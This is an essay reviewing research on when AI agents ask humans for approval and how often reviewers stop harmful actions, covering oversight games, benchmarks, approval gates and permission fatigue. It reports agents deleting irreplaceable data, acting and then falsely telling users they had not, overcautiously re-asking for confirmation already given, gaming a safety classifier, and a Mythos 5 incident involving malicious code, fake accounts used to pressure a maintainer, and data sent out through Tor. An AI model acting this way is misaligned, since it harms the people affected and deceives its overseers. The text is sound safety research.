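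A more serious weakness is that people refuse only the proposals they notice they do not understand, and a short, clear proposal can still be wrong. If developers also reward agents for getting approval, training will favour proposals that seem easy to follow, whether or not the reviewer has understood them. A strict rule would then stop obscure plans but not misleading ones.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Say a patient has a 40 per cent chance of dying without an operation and a 5 per cent chance of dying during one. A doctor who refuses the operation because the robot's technique is unfamiliar makes the more dangerous choice. Stopping a database migration halfway can leave the records in two incompatible pieces. Plaut accepts that some risks are unavoidable and would leave such decisions to the supervisor, who may choose to take the risk.

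Overman and Bayati's bound on lost performance has the same limit. If each correction lowers performance by at most ε compared with what the agent would have achieved, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 100ε. When the overseer shuts the agent down instead, the bound holds only if shutting down is nearly the best thing to do. Otherwise the overseer has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of refusing, which again requires judging the plan.

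### Help for the reviewer

Christiano considers this problem in *Learn policies or goals?*, another essay on Arbital. He suggests letting the person work with an AI assistant, and sees grounds for optimism as long as the two together are smart enough to evaluate the agent's actions. The assistant might argue against a proposed action, as in debate, or break it into parts that a person can check.

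Giving reviewers an AI assistant moves some of the trust to the assistant. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* warns of a chicken-and-egg problem, since the argument that the new system is safe relies on help from another AI system. It suggests deploying a system only if unaided people and people with AI help both conclude that it is safe. A company could apply this rule to single actions. Suppose unaided reviewers stop half of all harmful proposals and aided reviewers stop 80 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the two checks together stop 90 per cent. However, using both checks also blocks more good proposals, and the agent can never do anything that unaided people would judge unsafe.

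In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in capability grows. They set AI models against each other in four games where one side tries to get past oversight and the other tries to stop it. They gave every model an Elo rating for each role, using the system that ranks chess players, and compared it with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point gap in Elo means the stronger side should win ten times for every loss.

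They then fitted lines to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer if the check succeeds.

| Game | What the overseer does | Who gains more from general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
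|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find the one hostile player among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden sabotage in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The rate for debate is barely above the 50 per cent that a judge would get by guessing. As the gap widens, it stays close to that level, while the other three rates fall further.

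These numbers are discouraging, but they are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 300 points apart. The overseers were all AI models, and Engels and colleagues told the attackers to deceive them. In Wargames, the AI only had to describe an escape, which is much easier than carrying one out, and a third model decided whether it had succeeded.

Longer chains do not always help either, because every check has to succeed. Under the simplest version of the model, if the two sides are evenly matched at equal capability, a single check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time, while two checks across smaller gaps both succeed 5.8 per cent of the time. A chain helps only if the game already favours the overseer. For example, if a single check would succeed 91 per cent of the time, splitting it in two raises the figure to 94 per cent.

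Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to approving an agent's proposal. The attacker had to alter a program so that it still passed its normal tests but gave a wrong answer on one secret input. The overseer read the program five times and decided by majority vote whether to flag it. More capable attackers won more often, but only because they produced more working backdoors. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

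The overseer's success rate differs from the catch rate because the overseer also won when the attacker failed to build anything harmful. Within the range Engels and colleagues tested, the catch rate did not fall as attackers improved. That is mildly encouraging, although the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people. A stronger agent could still do more damage at the same catch rate, because more of its harmful plans would work.

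### How much harm remains

If a share p of high-stakes decisions would be harmful without any check, the ask rate r and the catch rate a determine how much harm is left:

share of decisions that are still harmful = p(1 − ra).

Suppose p is 1 per cent, the agent asks about 90 per cent of its harmful actions and the person stops 80 per cent of those. Then ra is 0.72, and 0.28 per cent of decisions are still harmful. With ten high-stakes decisions a week, that is about 1.5 harmful actions a year, compared with 5.2 if the agent never asks.

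| Ask rate (r) | Catch rate (a) | Share still harmful | Harmful actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1% | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75% | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02% | 0.1 |

If each harmful action is a catastrophe and decisions are independent, then at r = 0.9 and a = 0.8 the company has a 23 per cent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. Both rates have to be about 99 per cent to bring the expected number down to one every ten years.

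The agent may also be less likely to ask, and the person less likely to refuse, on the same hardest cases, because both may rely on the same signs of danger. A command to delete a database looks dangerous to everybody, but a subtle error in a safety assessment may look fine to both the agent and the reviewer, especially if the agent learned its standards from human judgements.

Suppose 80 per cent of harmful actions are easy to recognise. The agent asks about all of them, and the person stops 95 per cent. The other 20 per cent are hard to recognise. The agent asks about half of those, and the person stops a fifth of the ones it asks about. Overall, asking prevents 78 per cent of harmful actions, compared with 72 per cent in the example above. But hard cases make up 82 per cent of the harmful actions that get through. If each hard case does ten times as much damage as an easy one, asking prevents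 only 34 per cent of the damage.

A more capable agent will probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so hard cases will make up a larger share of its remaining harmful actions. If they make up half instead of a fifth, asking prevents about 53 per cent of harmful actions, even though neither the agent nor the person has become worse at either kind of case. The total may still fall if p falls fast enough. But a company that measured both rates on an older agent, or tested its reviewers on obvious mistakes, would overestimate its protection.

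The agent could also make the two rates fall together deliberately. Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. It could also word its proposals to win approval. Plaut proposes asking as part of training an aligned agent, not as a way to catch a misaligned one after release. Developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask. Whether that reason lasts will depend on how much the agent thinks it can still learn from the person.

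## Do AI agents ask when they should?

An agent that can ask a person for help can misjudge when to do so. If it asks too rarely, it does harm that a person could have stopped. If it asks about everything, it takes up time people need for important decisions, and its users may turn the questions off. Unlike the agents in the proofs, language-model agents have no fixed rule for asking, so researchers have to run experiments to learn when these agents ask.

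### Uncertainty, novelty and stakes

An agent might ask a human because it is unsure what to do (uncertainty), because it has not seen a situation like this before (novelty), or because a mistake would do serious harm (stakes). These reasons often apply together, but sometimes only one does.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest folder it could find and finished the job, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. But the folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation.

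A novelty trigger probably would not have stopped the agent, because a full disk is a routine problem and deleting a large folder is a routine fix. An uncertainty trigger probably would not have stopped it either, because the agent could be confident, correctly, that deleting the folder would free enough space. But it never checked whether anyone had another copy. A rule based on stakes, such as asking before deleting any data the agent did not create, would have caught the mistake.

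| Agent's next action | Is the agent unsure? | Is the case new to it? | Could a mistake do lasting damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the largest folder on a full disk | No | No | Yes |
| Choose between two names for a new file | Yes | No | No |
| Fix a typo in a rarely used programming language | No | Yes | No |
| Move live customer records to an unfamiliar database | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Uncertainty and novelty also lead agents to ask unnecessary questions, as Composer's clarifying questions showed. A better rule accounts for both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. If q is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and c is the loss from asking, a question that would prevent the harm is worthwhile when q × L is greater than c.

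If a question takes two minutes of someone's time and the folder holds the results of three weeks (30,240 minutes) of computation, the agent should ask if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 15,000. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure the deletion is safe should still ask, because the expected loss from deleting without asking is about 30 minutes, compared with two minutes for the question. If the folder holds temporary files that the computer can rebuild in ten minutes, the agent should ask only if the chance of harm is above 20 per cent.

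The rule needs good estimates of both q and L. Plaut reports that the probabilities language models give to multiple-choice answers closely match their accuracy after the first stage of training, but not after the later stages that turn them into chat assistants. The probabilities still help to tell right answers from wrong ones, so an agent could use them to rank its decisions by risk. But it could not rely on an exact figure such as 99.9 per cent, and at high stakes the difference between 99.9 and 99 per cent matters a lot. Estimating L is no easier. The agent with the full disk did not know what was in the folder, so a practical rule has to depend on the kind of action rather than on the agent's guess about the damage.

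### Asking only after the mistake

An early experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows how triggers based on uncertainty and novelty can fail. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running to the right.

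The researchers let this agent ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, for its next move. They tried five measures of the first agent's uncertainty, all based on the probabilities it gave to its possible moves. Asking always improved the first agent's results, but it mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it passed the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed since training.

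Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty detector, a separate program that learned what training levels looked like and scored how strange each new scene was. It did better than the uncertainty measures when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene. But an agent that asked at random moments did about as well as this detector and clearly better than the uncertainty measures. Random questions probably helped because some came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

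The screen image contained enough information to do much better. When the researchers trained a program directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, it asked on 11.4 per cent of steps with the coin in view and never when the coin was absent. A version that received only the first agent's internal representation did not respond to the coin at all. The first agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough, so it could not detect anything unusual about it.

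In later work on CoinRun and a maze game, Plaut and other colleagues found that a simple time-out did better than sophisticated novelty detectors. The agent asked for help if it had not solved a level after a while. This is a sensible rule for a game in which the coin stays in place while the agent waits for help. It would not have saved the experiment on the full disk, because that agent solved its problem on the first attempt and so would not have triggered the time-out.

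These agents were small networks trained on one game, while a language model is trained on text that covers far more of the world. That text includes advice to check for backups before deleting things, but the model may not apply it at the right moment.

### Recognising when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should do what the user wants in one task, but in the other the detail makes going ahead wrong or harmful, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For instance, an instruction may leave out a necessary fact, two records may contradict each other, or the agent may lack the tool it needs to check something. The tasks run in simulated environments, so the researchers could see what the agents did as well as what they wrote.

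An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random without reading the task can average at most 25 per cent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent, and the mean was 45.7 per cent. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1 per cent of those where they should not.

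The stakes made little difference. The models correctly held back 58.5 per cent of the time when a task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 61.8 per cent of the time when it involved only finding or reporting information. Seven of the 17 models refused less often when the task involved a change. Many of these changes were minor, so the comparison does not show how the models would treat the most serious actions. But an agent whose caution depends on the stakes should be at least somewhat more careful before changing something than before reporting information.

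Some of the failures were serious. Three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account did not have enough money. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and they raised the problem only after the user had lost the flight. In 2.6 per cent of the cases where an agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user it had not. This is worse than acting and saying nothing, because a user who believes nothing has happened will not try to repair the damage.

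In another 17.8 per cent of cases, the agent stopped without explaining why. That does no harm, but it gives nobody a chance to answer. The 59.1 per cent figure is only a rough guide to the ask rate r in the formula p(1 − ra), because silent stops count as failures and many of the tasks were not dangerous.

Agents that go ahead when they should ask often have the information they need to recognise the problem. On tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, the agent had already received a result that revealed it in 74 per cent of failures. More capable models did not reliably do better. If anything, a model that could complete the ordinary version of a task was slightly less likely to hold back on the version that called for it.

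Training can change how well models hold back. Newer Claude models correctly held back 13 percentage points more often than older ones, and newer Gemini models did so 22 points more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on tasks where it should hold back (79.0 per cent) than on those where it should act (76.5 per cent). In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at acting but worse at holding back. These opposite trends support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that developers have to train restraint as a separate skill.

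### Harm in successful runs

Tasks written to test restraint may contain more traps than ordinary work. Rahman and colleagues instead examined 2,518 runs of agents doing software engineering, operating computers and analysing scientific data. They searched the runs for possible unsafe actions and had AI judges read each whole run to decide which actions were unsafe. The audit flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75 per cent were irreversible, and in 97 per cent of cases the agent acted without acknowledging any risk.

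No more than 2.6 per cent of runs contained an unsafe action, but a company with 1,000 similar runs a day could still expect about 26 unsafe actions daily, 19 of them irreversible. The exact count is uncertain because the judges disagreed more about safety than about anything else. The audit also cannot be used to calculate an ask rate, because it counted only the harm that agents did and not the harm they avoided.

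The 97 per cent figure is the more informative one, because a trigger based on an agent's own doubts won't go off if the agent never mentions a risk. If agents had noted the risk and gone ahead, developers could try to make them stop at that point. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was running out of space and cleared files to keep going. Rahman and colleagues also found that agents were generally poor at noticing their mistakes. When nothing in the environment signalled an error, they caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

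### Telling agents to be careful

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent when to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri and colleagues found that language-model agents tend to act even when there are signs of danger. They then added a passage to the agents' standing instructions saying that an agent could quit, and should do so if it could not rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

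That is a large benefit from a few lines of text. The agents quit instead of asking because the researchers had no obvious expert for them to ask, so the experiment measures caution more than deference. An agent that could ask someone might lose even less helpfulness, since it could carry on after the answer.

Such instructions work better for some models than for others. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, gave agents 120 hazardous scenarios, in which they lacked some information or permission, and 24 safe ones, in which the user had supplied it. With no special instructions, GPT-4o held back in 53 per cent of the hazardous scenarios and completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks. When instructed to pause before risky actions, it held back in 83 per cent of the hazardous scenarios but completed only one of the safe tasks. It kept asking for confirmation that the user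 had already given. With the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly on the hazardous scenarios and completed more of the safe ones.

The study included few safe tasks, and all seven models in it now have successors. Even so, a developer who adds a warning to the instructions should measure both unnecessary stops and failures to stop, because a model that always stops will score very well on a test that contains only dangerous tasks.

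### An attack that the model called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had access to the internet and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

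*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case. The agent, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, all without asking anyone first. AISI found no real-world harm. According to its first report on the incident, AISI discovered the attack because its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

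The test's design partly explains the models' behaviour. According to the news site Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, without an apparent solution, and said this pushed the models towards more creative methods. The testers also had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they did not think a model with alignment training would need that instruction.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model realised it was doing harm. They recreated the situation in simulation, and also described situations to the model and asked what an attack would do. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. During the attacks, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. According to AISI, telling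 the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

Recognising harm did not make the model stop. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on an agent's own sense of the stakes, because the agent may judge correctly when questioned but not apply that judgement during a task. It also limits what developers can learn from asking a model about hypothetical cases, since a model could answer them all correctly and still have a low ask rate.

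The original targets were real, and the model attacked them on the same kind of reasoning it used in the replications, which were simulations, as a model might correctly suspect. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says it believes the test is not real. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies.

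Newer models behaved better in the replications. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because newer models are better at telling when they are being evaluated. If the second explanation is right, ask rates measured in tests will be too high by an unknown amount.

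### What an agent gains by waiting

An agent may also need a reason to ask, and uncertainty about its goal can provide one. The off-switch game, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) traces to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows how. In the game, an agent tries to do what a person wants but is not sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether it may act.

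Suppose an action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −10 if they do not, and the agent thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they do not. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 6 on average, because they allow the action when they want it and stop it when they do not. The agent therefore does best by leaving the decision to the person, even though nobody forces it to.

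The incentive to wait shrinks as the agent becomes more confident or the person less reliable. Let q again be the chance that the action is bad, and e the chance that the person makes the wrong choice. When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting beats acting only if e is smaller than q. An agent that is 99 per cent sure the action is good will therefore wait only for a person who is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. This situation is likely when the agent is more capable than the person it asks.

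High stakes help preserve the agent's incentive to wait. If the bad outcome is a loss of 500 instead of 10, the same agent gains by waiting for anyone who is wrong less than about 34 per cent of the time. But this works only if the agent doesn't underestimate the loss. An agent that mistakes an irreplaceable experiment for a folder of old files will calculate that it should go ahead.

Overman and Bayati's oversight game extends the choice over many steps. At each step, the agent either carries out its planned action or asks, and the person decides whether to trust or oversee it. The person can correct the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees at the same step. The game is meant for settings in which forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the agent submitting to oversight voluntarily.

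The agent and the person each have their own reward in this game, and the agent's reward determines when it asks. In the lava experiment, they shared a heavy penalty for lava, so a check was worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. If the agent's penalty had been 1 instead of 50, a check would have had to lower the risk by 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. With no penalty, the agent would have had no reason to ask.

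Nayebi proposes a design in which the agent's incentive to defer does not depend on its uncertainty. The agent has five separate objectives, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Deference is weighted so heavily that no gain on the task can outweigh it, so the agent waits for the person even when it is certain. By contrast, developers usually train language models on a single score that combines all these aims, so a large enough gain on one can make up for a loss on another.

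Nayebi's proof assumes that developers can train the agent to pursue the five objectives with only small errors. Even then, Nayebi proves that an agent can defer perfectly and still do more harm than good on average if the person approves harmful actions. To rule this out, the proof has to assume that the person refuses whenever refusing would be better than approving.

### The agent that does not want to ask

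An agent with a goal that people would reject has the opposite incentive, which is to act without asking. If it values an action at 10 and expects the person to refuse, it gets 0 by waiting for approval and 10 by acting. It could also ask about harmless actions to seem cooperative while staying silent about the one the person would refuse.

Plaut accepts this, but proposes that the agent ask a human as part of its training, which can continue after release, rather than as a way to monitor misaligned systems. The trained agent should have the same reason to ask as the agent in the off-switch game.

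This fairly answers the objection that asking cannot catch a schemer, because asking was never meant to. Most of the failures above can also be explained without a hidden goal. An agent that wipes out an experiment to free disk space would presumably have welcomed a warning. But developers still have to know which kind of agent they have before they can rely on its questions, and the training meant to make it ask honestly depends on the same oversight that its questions are meant to support. Mythos 5 does not fit neatly into either category. It was working on the task AISI had given it, but it deceived a stranger to carry out that task and gave poor excuses for the deception.

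### Approval gates

Developers can avoid relying on the agent's decision to ask by putting a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate is an ordinary program that runs outside the model. When the agent tries to use a tool listed as needing approval, the gate holds the action until a person approves it. The gate does this regardless of how the model assesses the situation, even if a malicious web page has caused the model to ignore its instructions.

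Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built a gate that checks whether the agent has all the information the tool requires, whether it can confirm the facts it is relying on (for example, that an earlier step worked), and whether the user has explicitly authorised this particular action. A fixed rule cannot easily make the last check, because a user may write "go ahead and delete the staging database" without using the word "yes". The researchers gave that check to a second AI model, which could read the conversation but not the agent's reasoning.

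With the gate, all seven models performed similarly. They held back in 87.5 to 91 per cent of the hazardous scenarios, compared with 51 to 80 per cent with no special measures, and completed 75 to 92 per cent of the safe tasks. GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24 safe tasks with the gate, compared with one under written instructions alone. The remaining hazardous cases may not all have been harmful, since Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest that in some of them the agent declined by itself and never reached the gate.

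These results come from simulated work in personnel and computer operations, where the researchers knew which tools were dangerous. In a real deployment, someone has to list the dangerous tools. That is manageable for an agent with a few dozen tools, but a company with hundreds of tools needs people who understand each one and have the authority to set the rules.

A list of tools also misses harm that an agent does with permitted tools. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AgentAbstain, audited agents on 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Most of the violations involved opening files or records outside the task, or passing information to another agent that should not have received it. A gate on the tool for deleting records would not stop an agent from reading the wrong patient's file with a tool it uses routinely.

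General-purpose tools are especially hard to gate, because an agent that can run any command can delete a folder in many different ways, and the gate has to recognise all of them. In Rahman and colleagues' audit, searching the text for fixed patterns missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion command straight to Railway with a token it had found, so a gate on a dedicated "delete database" tool would not have caught it. Mythos 5 impersonated other people by opening an account on a software site, which a list of dangerous commands would probably not have included.

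A developer can instead list the actions an agent may take without asking, and hold all others for human review. This catches harmful actions that nobody anticipated, but it also holds up many harmless ones, which leaves reviewers as little time for each request as when agents ask about too many safe decisions.

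## Do people stop bad actions when they are asked?

An approval gate can make an agent ask before acting, but a person can still approve a harmful action. The catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that people stop, depends on how many requests they get, how rare the harmful ones are, what the prompt shows, how much time they have and how easy it is to refuse. In one experiment with more than a thousand people, they stopped about one in seven harmful proposals.

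### When 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless

Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 1,000 requests a day, one of which would do serious harm. A reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 99.9 per cent of the time but lets through 365 harmful actions a year.

A more careful reviewer might stop 80 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly refuse 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Harmful actions would fall to 73 a year, but accuracy would fall to 98 per cent. This reviewer would refuse about 21 requests on an average day, about 20 of them harmless. A manager who looked only at accuracy, or at complaints about delays, would prefer the reviewer who approves everything. The careful reviewer would also get little encouragement from the results, because only one refusal in 26 prevents harm.

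The approval rate alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. A reviewer who approves 97 per cent of the 1,000 daily requests refuses 30 a day. Those 30 could include the harmful request every day or never, so the reviewer could be stopping anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of harmful requests.

### What users approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 per cent. Most of the prompts are probably for routine commands, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex, because the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different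 design.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. About 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of internal users at OpenAI let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python", which in effect approves any Python program the agent writes.

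People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step. That is a sensible way to supervise work that people can undo, but the PocketOS agent finished its deletion in nine seconds, which left little time for anyone to interrupt it.

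In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. People were less involved in the most complex tasks (67 per cent of actions) than in the simplest (87 per cent). Claude made these classifications one action at a time, with little information about the surrounding system, and a human in the loop may not have read the agent's request.

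### How many harmful requests people catch

Researchers have to plant harmful requests to measure how often people catch them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate of 13.6 per cent, an agent that always asks would still carry out about 86 per cent of its harmful actions.

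The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts. But low stakes do not easily explain why testers did so much worse later, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

People did better in experiments where bad requests were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to rule on every action refused 60 per cent of the overreaching actions. They may have welcomed some of the others, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 also let it permanently delete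 an old work timesheet.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers stopped 45 per cent of the harmful ones.

These results fit the idea that people miss a larger share of harmful requests when such requests are rare, although the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and kinds of harm. A company that tests its reviewers on a set of requests where half are harmful will probably overestimate how well they catch them at work.

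### What the prompt shows

In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, a few steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse. The researchers compared four prompts, each shown to 20 people.

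| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

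Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of organising them is uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people missed 7 of 30 cases with either of the two fuller prompts.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, 1,000 requests a day would take four and a half hours with the shortest prompt and more than nine with the best one.

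People who approve a bad action often don't know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is in the script to run.

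*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a check made before a command is allowed, which runs the command in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and reports what changed. In one test, a user asked for a database update that would also have deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to block the command. An AI model read these reports, but a person could too, since they were typically under a kilobyte, compared with over 60 for the raw record.

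Reviewers can stop harm without recognising it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate them. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to be manipulated than when they used the site themselves, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they noticed fewer of the tricks, and several missed actions by the agent because the screen changed too fast.

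### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to automate human review because it was already too slow for AI training. A person watched agents learn slowed-down versions of three Atari games and blocked every move that would cause a catastrophe. The researchers had to invent the catastrophes: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained to copy the person's decisions took over.

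In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames but never reached zero. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, so training rewarded it for finding deaths that the classifier did not recognise. One early classifier failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels, and the retrained classifier let through a twentieth as many deaths.

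Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes heavily without blocking them. Those agents never stopped causing catastrophes, so continued training could not replace a check that stayed in place. In Pong, the agent went so long without a catastrophe that it forgot to avoid them, and it had to cause another to relearn this.

The human labour needed to train the classifier is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

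In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples, so collecting them took about four and a half hours. If the agent had attempted a catastrophe once in 1,000 observations, collecting them would have taken 27 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. So the safer an agent is, the longer it takes to teach a classifier to recognize the remaining dangers. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

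The researchers had also chosen catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment with no skill at the game. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk about the same experiments, Evans contrasts this with a truck speeding on a slippery road, where the last chance to prevent a crash may pass well before anyone sees the danger. Evans suggests blocking actions long before they become dangerous, to leave a margin for human error.

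### What happens while the agent waits

Traffic keeps moving while a car waits for advice, unlike an Atari game, which a researcher can slow down. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Stopping is usually a car's safest fallback, but in a gridlocked city a stopped car can block an ambulance.

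Agents with the same design tend to become unsure at the same time, so average demand is a bad basis for staffing. For example, a company might normally get 10 requests a minute and employ enough people to answer 20. If an outage raises demand to 60 a minute for an hour, 2,400 requests pile up. The last request in the queue waits two hours, and the staff need four hours to catch up after demand returns to normal.

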